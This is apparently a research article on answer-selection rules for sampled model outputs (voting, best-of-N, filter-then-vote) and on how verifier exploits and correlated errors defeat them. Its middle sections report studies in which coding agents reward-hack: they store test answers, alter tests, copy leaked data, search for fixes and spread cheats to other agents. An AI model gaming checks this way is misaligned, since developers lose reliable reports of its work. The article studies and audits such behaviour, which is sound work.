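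The proof that voting alone and best-of-N alone both fall short constructs a bad case for each. In the case against voting, several wrong answers are each more common than the correct one. They take all k places, and drawing more samples makes this more certain. The result also covers weighted votes, even with a perfect verifier, but it relies on inferior answers keeping a positive weight. If answers are simply right or wrong, a perfect verifier avoids the problem by giving wrong ones a weight of zero.

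The counterexample for best-of-N includes several rare wrong answers that the verifier overrates. A larger pool is more likely to contain them, and the loss grows at least in proportion to ε√(N/k) until it reaches a constant.

In practice nobody knows p, so the threshold is a guess. The team used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 500 responses to each MATH-500 problem and chose among them with a reward model.

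| Rule | One submission | Ten submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 83.6% | 90.0% |
| Plain vote | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, t = 0.5% | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Best-of-Majority, t = 1.5% | 87.4% | 89.8% |

The gain over a plain vote with one submission is at most one point, or five problems. On AIME 2024, best-of-N tended to get worse as the pool grew from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority stayed fairly stable and beat both alternatives with 200 or more samples.

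A small change in the threshold can affect exploits much more than average accuracy. If the exploits in the running example all give the same answer, best-of-N with 500 samples returns that answer 92% of the time. A threshold of 0.5% keeps any answer that appears at least three times, so the exploits' answer is kept and selected in 46% of pools. A threshold of 1.5% requires eight appearances and reduces this to about 0.4%.

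### Filtering by score first or by frequency first

Replacing the lowest-scoring candidate in the pool that ends in 46 with a second one that ends in 53 and scores 0.97 shows how the rules respond to a repeated exploit.

| Rule | Original pool | With a second exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 46 | 46 (5 votes to 3) |
| Best-of-N | 53 | 53 |
| Vote among scores of at least 0.7 | 47 | 47 (3 votes to 2) |
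| Summed scores | 46 | 47 (2.55 to 2.50) |
| Log-odds weights, b₀ = 0.5 | 47 | 53 (7.4 to 5.3) |
| Linear weights, b₀ = 0.5 | 47 | 47 (1.05 to 0.95) |
| Average score minus first penalty, α = 0.5 | 47 | 53 (0.59 to 0.56) |
| Average score minus square-root penalty, α = 1 | 47 | 53 (0.099 to 0.091) |
| Majority-of-the-Bests, m = 3 | 47 | 53 (49% to 39%) |
| Best-of-Majority, t = 20% | 47 | 53 (0.975 to 0.85) |

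Five rules that worked with one exploit fail with two, even though correct candidates still outnumber exploits. Equal voting above a cutoff still works because a very high score adds no extra weight to a vote. Summing the scores works here only because the ordinary error lost a vote.

Dropping rare answers first removes any exploit below the frequency threshold, whatever its score, and works especially well against scattered exploits. It does not stop exploits above the threshold. Suppose a shared, top-scoring exploit makes up 5% of the samples in the running example. Best-of-Majority with a threshold of 1.5% returns it, even though correct candidates are six times as common. Majority-of-the-Bests with m = 32 also fails, because the exploit wins 81% of the resamples. Filter-then-vote with a score threshold returns the correct answer, which is expected to receive votes from 27% of the samples,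 against 5% for the exploit. Best-of-Majority would exclude the exploit if it used the threshold from the proof, 3p/4 or 22.5%, but setting that threshold requires knowing how often the generator is right.

The two orders also miss different correct answers. Suppose 1% of samples are correct and the most common wrong answer makes up 5%, with the verifier accepting 90% of correct candidates and 10% of each wrong answer. In a large pool, filter-then-vote picks the correct answer, because it keeps about 0.9% of all samples as votes for that answer and at most 0.5% for any other. Best-of-Majority with a threshold of 1.5% discards the correct answer before scoring, so even a perfect verifier could not recover it. If the verifier accepted 20% of the most common wrong answer, filter-then-vote would fail too. Best-of-Majority with a threshold of 0.5% could still succeed, because the correct answer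 only has to pass the threshold and have the highest average score.

No rule of this kind can distinguish a lone correct answer from a lone exploit. If 53 had been the correct answer in the original pool, with the same scores, best-of-N would have selected the correct answer and every other rule in the table would have selected a wrong one.

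## Measuring how often exploits occur and whether they agree

Filter-then-vote returns an exploit when one exploited answer gets more votes than the correct answer. How many votes that answer gets depends on the exploit frequency, e, and on the share of exploits that give the most common exploit answer, written s. If the verifier accepts every exploit, N samples produce about N × e × s votes for that answer. The voting condition then becomes

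p × a > e × s.

Developers need to measure s only on problems where e is at least p × a, because s cannot exceed 1. In the running example, e is far too low for agreement to matter.

### Auditing the high scorers

To estimate e and s, a developer can sample many candidates on one problem, apply the verifier, and check the accepted ones by a more reliable method, such as extra tests or expert review. Rejected candidates need no check because they get no vote. In the running example, the verifier accepts 34.45% of all samples, and 1.45% of those are exploits, so exploits make up 0.5% of all samples. The check will also find ordinary errors that the verifier accepted. These also get votes, so the developer should record the answer of every wrong candidate.

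The stronger check must not have the same gaps as the verifier. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared several checks on 154 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They showed coding agents most of the tests and held back 30%, up to ten per problem. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

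A model judge that read the programs did better. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 missed no known case and raised one false alarm. Judges do worse on larger tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which a judge missed 16.7% of exploits and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those error rates, if 1% of runs were exploits, only about 15% of the flags would be correct, so a person would have to confirm each one.

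### How many candidates to check

If exploits make up a share r of the candidates in an audit, n independent checks find none with probability (1 − r)^n. Ruling out a rate of r with 95% confidence means making this probability 5% or less, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

| Rate to rule out | Checks needed if none finds an exploit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
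| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, if n checks find no exploits, they rule out exploit rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 checks if none finds an exploit and 473 if one does. If the check misses one exploit in six, ruling out that rate takes about 360 checks even when none finds an exploit.

Small audits can miss many exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used fixed rules to detect exploits in the logs of AI agents, then reviewed 50 runs that the rules had not flagged. None contained an exploit. By the formula, the rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as 5.8%, close to the 6.5% that the rules found across all models and tasks.

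Two shortcuts reduce the number of checks needed. If exploits always outrank correct candidates, checking the top scorer among 598 samples is as informative as checking all 598. This shortcut fails when many candidates tie for first place, as they do with pass-or-fail tests. On problems with short answers, the developer only has to check each distinct answer once, because every candidate in an answer group gives the same answer. The developer still needs enough samples for rare exploits to appear.

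The result applies only to the population that the developer sampled. Checking one candidate on each of 299 problems can rule out an average rate of 1%, but it provides little evidence about any single problem. If one problem in 200 produced only exploits, this audit would still find no exploits 22% of the time. Ruling out a 1% rate separately on each of 500 problems would take 149,500 samples. Checking the leading answers on every problem, then sampling more heavily wherever a wrong answer has many votes, would take fewer samples.

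### Measuring agreement

The share of exploits in the largest group overstates agreement when an audit finds only a few exploits. With one exploit the share is always 100%, and with two it is at least 50%. Counting matching pairs avoids this bias. If ten exploits on one problem form a group of four, a group of two and four single answers, seven of the 45 possible pairs match, or about 16%.

This percentage estimates the collision index among exploits, C, which is the sum of the squared shares of all exploit answers. The largest share, s, lies between C and √C. C is at least s², because it includes that term, and at most s, because no share exceeds s and the shares add up to 1. With C = 0.16, s is between 0.16 and 0.4, apart from sampling error.

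Finding enough exploits is the difficult part. At an exploit frequency of 0.5%, finding ten takes about 2,000 samples of the same problem. Developers can combine pairs from many problems, as long as both exploits in each pair come from the same problem, but the result is an average across those problems.

Most published studies count how often models exploit a task but do not report whether the exploits share an answer. These counts give an estimate related to e but none of s, so the safe assumption is that all the exploits agree.

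### Tests with planted loopholes

Natural exploits may be too rare to study, so some researchers build tasks with known loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds loopholes to text-based games, such as a file containing the solution or a flaw in the code that enforces the rules. Software records whenever a model uses one, so nobody has to judge the run afterwards. Across 12 models and 21 games, models used a loophole in an average of 17.2% of runs of three games each. The rate was 34.8% for flaws in rule enforcement but only 3.8% for a loophole that let a model alter its opponent's instructions. Some of these uses may have been accidental, for example when a model opened a file while exploring.

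In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in data. Seven agents had to write programs that predict a value from a table of numbers. In one task, the public test data contained near-copies of training rows, so a program could copy the stored values instead of learning a pattern. Copying improves the score on the public data but not on the hidden data, which has no near-copies. Two model judges reviewed both scores and the final programs, and classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments. Among its other runs, the rate was 46.8%. Explicitly telling agents to avoid such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

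Planting loopholes in tasks shows how readily an agent uses them, but not how often ordinary tasks contain them. If 10% of a developer's tasks had a loophole and agents used it 57% of the time, the average exploit rate across all tasks would be 5.7%. The rate would still be 57% on the tasks with a loophole, where the vote is needed.

### Rates on more natural tasks

Thaman tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The tasks contained shortcuts like those in ordinary test set-ups, such as leftover files with information about the answer. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The 0% results are compatible with true rates of up to 1.3%.

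Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, gave agents between two and ten hours for each of 20 large software projects. They reviewed all 1,300 runs with the help of a model judge. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, and in 10.2% (132 runs) it submitted work that contained a deliberate bypass of the checks. The final checks caught all 132, so none earned a reward. A wrong candidate counts as an exploit only if it gets past the verifier, so the audit found no exploits in 1,300 runs. By the formula, this puts the average exploit frequency below about 0.23%. However, the audit could detect only bypasses that left traces in the logs or set off an alarm, so it might have missed those that succeeded.

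Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied attempts by nine coding models on 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects. Each model tried each task three times in a sealed environment that did not contain the published fix, so searching for it could not succeed. Eight of the models searched for the fix to varying degrees, while Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui regarded as cheating. Seven of those eight models searched for the fix on one compiler task, and none did on two other tasks. Gui does not give an overall rate of searching.

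| Study | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 0% to 13.9%, by model | Use of a shortcut, even if the result was correct |
| Gabor and colleagues, clear problems | 0.7% to 2.1%, by agent | Stored test answers or altered test files |
| Gabor and colleagues, ambiguous problems | 22% to 44%, by agent | Stored test answers |
| Prasad and colleagues | 20.8% to 76.1%, by agent | Final programs that relied on a shortcut |
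| Roth and colleagues | 8.5% to 28.5%, by model | Any use of a loophole in a three-game run |
| Desai and colleagues | 0% to 26.0%, by model | Bypasses in submitted work, none of which succeeded |

### Why the rates differ

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A model that copies the right answer from a leftover file has broken the rules, but its vote goes to the correct answer. Thaman's rates include such runs, and the searches that Gui observed would have produced the correct fix if they had worked. Rates of rule-breaking can therefore overstate the threat to a vote, but they can also understate it because they leave out accidental exploits. In the study by Gabor and colleagues, four honest programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one because they were too slow or missed a special case. The researchers treated these as false alarms, but a filter based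 on the visible tests would have given each program a vote.

Task difficulty also affects how often exploits occur. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks that kept the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly. The exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Gabor and colleagues found by far their highest rates on nine ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. On some of these, an honest program has almost no chance of passing.

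The environment can affect the exploit rate as much as the model does. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring code and added checks on intermediate steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Developers who lower e this way can rely less on the vote.

Models' exploit-rate rankings change from one benchmark to another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in the study by Prasad and colleagues, while its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, had one of the lowest in the study by Desai and colleagues, at 0.5%. METR's figures also vary widely. Roth and colleagues cite its June 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite a METR count for GPT-5 of 18 in 789 runs (2.3%) on RE-Bench and a second set of tasks. Developers therefore have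 to measure the rate for their own combination of model, task and verifier.

Exploit rates also differ between tasks, which an average doesn't show. The overall rate of 57.1% found by Prasad and colleagues combines 82.5% on one kind of task, 72.5% on another and 16.3% on the third. In the study by Desai and colleagues, attempts were concentrated on tasks where the agent had to rebuild existing software. An average of 10% over 20 tasks could mean that 10% of the runs on every task are exploits, or that every run on two tasks is an exploit and the other 18 tasks have none. The vote can succeed on all 20 tasks in the first case but must fail on two in the second. Desai and colleagues ran each combination of agent and model only five times per task, and five runs without an exploit are still consistent with a rate of up to 45%.

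### When one exploit leads to another

The formulas above assume that candidates are independent. That assumption is reasonable when each candidate comes from a separate run with the same prompt, but it fails when candidates share a memory, a conversation or a collection of earlier work.

Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering the earlier games. Models often took several games to find the planted solution file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Ten answers from one such run are therefore far from ten independent votes, and they provide less evidence in an audit than ten independent answers would. If 300 candidates come from 30 runs of ten, and each run contains either only exploits or none, the audit has 30 independent observations. Finding no exploits then rules out only rates above 9.5%, whereas with 300 independent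 candidates it would rule out rates above 1%.

Exploits can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that a program could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

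Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Models varied, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

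In one of Vaid's experiments, the faulty test accepts only one output, so all the programs that pass it agree on that input. Comparing the text of the programs would have made the cheats look independent, because every agent that cheated wrote original code.

Some exploits work on many problems. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that simple text patterns easily fooled model-based checkers that write out their reasoning when checking mathematics answers. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that "solved" all 34 remaining problems by exploiting one flaw in a proof checker, after the trick spread through a shared library.

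A vote can fail even when exploits are rare on average, if they tend to occur together. Suppose 5% of candidates are exploits and most of the others are correct. If the exploits occur independently, a large pool almost never contains enough of them to win. But if an exploit spreads through the whole pool whenever one appears, 5% of pools consist entirely of exploits, and the vote fails on all of them. Generating each candidate without access to the other runs prevents exploits from spreading this way.

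### Which settings meet the voting condition

The table below applies the voting condition to the measured rates. Every reported exploit counts as a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and honest, correct work counts as accepted except where the tests are known to reject it. The last column shows how many of the exploits can agree on one answer before the correct answer loses.

| Setting | Honest and correct | Exploits | Share of exploits that can agree |
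|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | At least 67.3% | 13.9% | All |
| Gabor and colleagues, Claude Code, clear problems | 42.1% | 6.2% | All |
| Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5, ambiguous problems | 22.2% | 44.4% | Less than 50% |
| Prasad and colleagues, near-copies of training rows | At most 27.5% | 72.5% | Less than 38% |
| Prasad and colleagues, shared sources in training and test data | At most 17.5% | 82.5% | Less than 21% |
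| Vaid, agents working alone | 0% accepted | 7% | None |

The top two settings pass on average, even if all the exploits agree. The 6.2% for Claude Code represents nine programs that passed the visible tests but were not fully correct, including accidental failures. The next three settings fail unless the exploits are well scattered. Such scatter seems unlikely for the near-copies task, because programs that copy the same stored values will make nearly identical predictions on the public data. Honest programs learn slightly different patterns and may agree less closely.

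Voting among high-scoring candidates fails on Vaid's problems for a different reason. Every correct program fails the faulty test, so a filter that requires candidates to pass all the tests removes every correct vote. The cheating programs then win whether 7% or 94% of the agents cheat. If only 7% cheated, a vote without the filter would favour the honest programs, provided they were correct and their outputs agreed.

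A low exploit rate also doesn't ensure that voting works when the filter keeps a fixed number of top scorers. In the third task of Prasad and colleagues, the data contained no pattern to learn, and 16.3% of the runs produced a misleadingly high public score. Since those runs outrank the honest ones, a top-k rule would have to keep more than 32.6% of the candidates before the honest runs could outnumber them.

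In the work of Desai and colleagues, correct solutions have a comfortable lead over accepted bypasses only because the final checks are strict. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs, and no combination of agent and model solved as many as 30% of the tasks. If the verifier accepted every bypass, correct solutions would have at best a narrow lead on average, and would probably lose the vote on tasks where bypasses were concentrated.

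Even settings that pass on average may fail on particular problems. Gabor and colleagues ran Claude Code once on each problem, so its nine accepted wrong programs came from nine different problems. Its 61 correct programs came from other problems and cannot outvote them. Whether the vote would succeed on those nine problems depends on how often Claude Code solves them in repeated attempts, which cannot be measured from a single run.

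## When most samples share the same wrong answer

A large enough vote almost always returns the answer a model gives most often, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose that on the earlier counting problem a model gives the correct answer, 47, in 40% of its samples and 53 in the other 60%. Voting lowers its accuracy from 40% to 35% with three samples, 27% with nine, and about 2% with 101.

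*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the term "modal ceiling" for the limit on plain voting described earlier, which is the share of problems where the most common answer is correct. A filtered vote has the same kind of ceiling, which is the share of problems where the most common answer among the candidates that pass the filter is correct.

### How often voting lowers accuracy

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* compares the accuracy of a single sample with the expected accuracy of a vote among 64, separately for each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question at least 64 times.

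Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because voting can't lower accuracy on a question by more than the model's original accuracy on it. A model that is right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, whereas one that is right 40% of the time, with its errors split among the other options, can gain 60. The largest gain on a single question was 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest loss was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

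The count includes questions on which the loss was tiny, so it overstates how much harm voting did. Llama's results are less surprising than Qwen's because Llama was barely better than random guessing, which gets 25%. The hypotheses came from 47 of the questions, and the finding held on the other 151, where the rates were 60.3% and 65.6%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a choice between two options. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and independently of the others. A larger jury (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is then more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches 100% as the jury grows. With p = 0.6, a jury of nine is right 73% of the time and a jury of 101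 about 98% of the time.

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts and methods.

Separate runs of one model with the same prompt are independent on any given problem, but they tend to be wrong on the same problems, because some problems are hard for that model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 30% of the time on the rest, which averages 60%. On a problem chosen at random, a sample is wrong with probability 40%. But if one sample is wrong, the problem is probably a hard one, and the chance that a second sample is also wrong rises to 62.5%.

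Samples are independent if we look at one problem at a time, but then the jury theorem's other assumption, that each sample is more likely to be right than wrong, fails on the hard problems. It holds only on average across problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a very large group is then right only as often as circumstances make each voter more likely to be right than wrong, plus half of the cases in which both are equally likely. If all the wrong samples on each hard problem give the same answer, a large vote in this example is right on 50% of the problems, compared with 60% for a single sample and the almost 100% that the jury theorem would have predicted for the vote.

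### The effective number of votes

The correlation r measures how strongly two samples tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 if the samples are independent and 1 if they are always both right or both wrong. For samples from one model, r is the variance of the model's accuracy across problems divided by p(1 − p), where p is its average accuracy. In the example above, the variance is 0.09 and p(1 − p) is 0.24, so r is 0.375.

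Correlation limits how much a larger vote can help. The share of correct votes among N samples has variance

(p(1 − p)/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r).

With independent votes, this shrinks towards zero as N grows. With correlated votes it approaches p(1 − p)r, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out. Since n independent votes have variance p(1 − p)/n, setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent votes that would be equally precise:

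effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Eight votes with r = 0.3 are worth 8/3.1, or 2.6 independent votes. However large N becomes, the result stays below 1/r.

| Samples (N) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A group of correlated voters can still be more accurate than a single voter. In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved that Condorcet's conclusion about large groups still holds if the average correlation between voters, r, is low enough. A standard inequality shows that the chance that no more than half of the votes are correct is at most v/(v + (p − ½)²), where p is a single voter's chance of being correct and v is the variance of the vote share. For a very large group, this bound is smaller than a single voter's error rate whenever r is below ((p − ½)/p)², which is roughly 0.08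 for p = 0.7 and 0.20 for p = 0.9. Because the inequality gives only an upper bound on the group's error, voting may also help at higher correlations.

Measured correlations are well above these limits. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and found correlations of roughly 0.45 to 0.6, which made 32 samples equivalent to only 1.7 to 2.1 independent votes. Qwen2.5-7B was right in 79% of single samples. If its samples were independent, a vote among 32 would be right 100% of the time, but the actual figure was 81.9%. Mistral-7B was right in 43% of single samples, and its vote would be right 20.6% of the time under independence, but the actual figure was 42.4%. Correlation removes most of the benefit of voting when a model is usually right and most of the harm when it is usually wrong.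 Yu and colleagues counted a vote as right only if more than half of the samples were correct, so returning the most common answer would do at least as well.

The effective number describes precision across a set of problems, and it can mislead when applied to one problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* uses it for estimating a model's average score, where ten thousand attempts at a single problem are about as informative as two. The effective number does not show whether the wrong samples agree. In the example with r = 0.375, 70% of the samples on each hard problem are wrong. The correlation is the same whether those samples all give one answer or split evenly among seven. In the first case, a large vote fails on every hard problem. In the second, each wrong answer gets 10% of the votes, and the correct answer wins with 30%.

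### Measuring whether wrong samples agree

The collision index captures this difference. If a problem has n wrong samples, and n_a of them give wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers. Suppose eight samples include two correct ones, and the other six end in 53, 53, 53, 51, 51 and 44. Four of the 15 possible pairs match, so C is 0.27. Squaring the shares of the three answers and adding them would give 0.39, which is too high because it also matches each sample with itself. The correct answer loses this vote by three to two.

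Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used the index to study what changes when a model reasons at length before it answers. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one cannot settle this, because the two usually differ in training data and size as well. In Qwen3 models, a setting turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights (the model's learned parameters), so Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, along with four other models. Each of these eight set-ups answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 samples.

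The table shows the results for the two Qwen3 models. A problem is at risk if fewer than half of its samples are correct. Each cell gives the figure with reasoning off, then with reasoning on.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Problems at risk, 8B | Problems at risk, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
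| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the smaller model produced 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it. On the multiple-choice tests, both modes used all the options, but with reasoning the wrong samples were more concentrated on one of them.

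The model makes fewer mistakes with reasoning on, and the problems it still gets wrong may be ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. To account for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such problems, and the index was higher with reasoning in all nine. Many of the individual differences are too uncertain to be convincing on their own, so the evidence is their consistent direction, and it comes from only one family of models. Among all eight set-ups, the four that reasoned had higher indices than the four that did not on MATH-500, with some overlap on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

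### Why more agreement did not make voting less useful

Across the ten comparisons, reasoning also reduced the average share of at-risk problems from 36.9% to 13.6%.

A vote fails when the correct samples are in the minority and enough of the wrong ones agree. With reasoning, the correct samples are less often in the minority, but when they are, the wrong samples agree with each other more. On problems where one to three of the eight samples were correct, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others.

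Reasoning had almost no net effect on the proportional benefit of voting on MATH-500. Going from one sample to a vote among eight cut the average error rate by about a quarter in both groups, from 4.3% to 3.2% for the four reasoning models and from 13.7% to 10.2% for the other four. The drop in percentage points was larger without reasoning, but only because those models made about three times as many errors to begin with.

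This balance does not hold on the other four benchmarks combined, where voting removed 16% of the errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the other models. The difference between 9.8% and 14.4% could also be due to chance, since the reasoning models left few problems to measure it on.

Althoubi also tested whether weighting votes by a model's own confidence could improve the result. The seven weighting methods used signals such as the probability of the answer, the length of the response and the model's judgement of its own work. Each method was tested on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correcting for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. When they disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

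These tests covered only weighting, so they do not rule out a gain from filtering out low-confidence candidates. They also used signals from the generator itself, while the gains from weighting reported earlier came from separately trained reward models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer was a sign of correctness with reasoning off but a sign of error with reasoning on. A developer who changes this setting therefore needs to recheck what high confidence indicates before using it to weight or filter candidates.

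### Agreement as evidence of correctness

A large majority is weak evidence that an answer is right if wrong samples can agree with each other. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. For each question, they drew 50 samples and recorded the share that gave the most common answer. This share was weakly related to correctness, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (1 is a perfect match).

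Samples from the largest model, GPT-4.1, agreed with each other the most. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller check with Claude Opus 4.7, using ten samples on each of 48 questions, the samples agreed this strongly on 88% of questions, and 36% of those shared answers were wrong.

Many of the errors recurred whenever someone repeated the question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement. Some of these may be errors in the benchmark, since Ding found a few questions that seemed ambiguous or wrongly marked. Others may be due to the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample is too small for a precise figure.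 Developers can shuffle the options between samples so that a bias towards one letter spreads votes across different answers.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* also tested whether agreement among answers can indicate when voting is safe. Its rule returned the most common of eight answers if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise held a vote among 64. This reduced the average number of samples but did not improve accuracy. Llama was slightly less accurate on the questions with the highest agreement (28.6%) than on those with the lowest (30.4%).

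*When Self-Consistency Backfires* also found that a score can distinguish right from wrong answers across questions but not within one. It measured how much more probable Qwen's chosen option was than the next most probable one. Across all questions, this gap exceeded a high cutoff for 82% of correct samples and 76% of wrong ones. The difference disappeared between correct and wrong samples of the same question. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, Qwen typically favoured the chosen answer by odds of hundreds of millions to one. A filter has to choose among candidates for the same problem, so developers should test whether a verifier's scores separate right from wrong answers within each problem. Good overall separation may only mean that the verifier gives higher scores on easy problems.

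In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples and the model's greedy answer are all wrong and have the same meaning. They counted such errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that a plain vote cannot correct.

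Newer models can show the same pattern. Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on 172 questions about short videos. The runs scored 76.1%, 78.5% and 80.2%, and a majority vote scored 77.4%. Saluru attributes this to misreadings that recurred in at least two runs. The vote scored less than one percentage point below the runs' average, a difference of fewer than two questions, so the result shows little more than that voting did not help.

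### What makes wrong samples agree

Samples can agree on a wrong answer even when they are independent. If a wrong answer has a probability of 60%, about 60% of independent samples will give it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether this is enough to explain the agreement seen in practice.

They used questions that a model had answered in several runs of many samples each. For each question, they set one run aside and used the others to estimate the probability of each answer. They then simulated runs by drawing independent samples with those probabilities. Among runs in which a wrong answer won, they compared the average agreement in the simulated runs with that in the real ones.

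For five open Qwen and Gemma models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. For Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The remaining agreement may be due to Ding's participants writing their own prompts, which could make the probabilities differ from run to run. A simulation that allowed for such differences more than accounted for the gap. The open models all used one fixed procedure, so the comparison cannot show whether GPT-4.1 behaves differently.

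These results fit the account at the start of this section, in which each problem has fixed answer probabilities and voting identifies the most probable answer. They do not explain why a particular wrong answer is so probable. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the training data is the cause.

### When filter-then-vote fails

Neither a common wrong answer nor a blind spot in the verifier is enough on its own to make filter-then-vote fail. The table shows three versions of a problem. In each, 30% of the samples are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those, so the correct answer receives votes from 27% of all samples.

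| Situation | Share of samples with the wrong answer | Acceptance rate | Votes for it, as a share of all samples | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator often makes a mistake that the verifier catches | 50% | 10% | 5% | Correct answer |
| The verifier has a blind spot that the generator rarely hits | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | Correct answer |
| The generator often makes a mistake that the verifier misses | 50% | 100% | 50% | Wrong answer |

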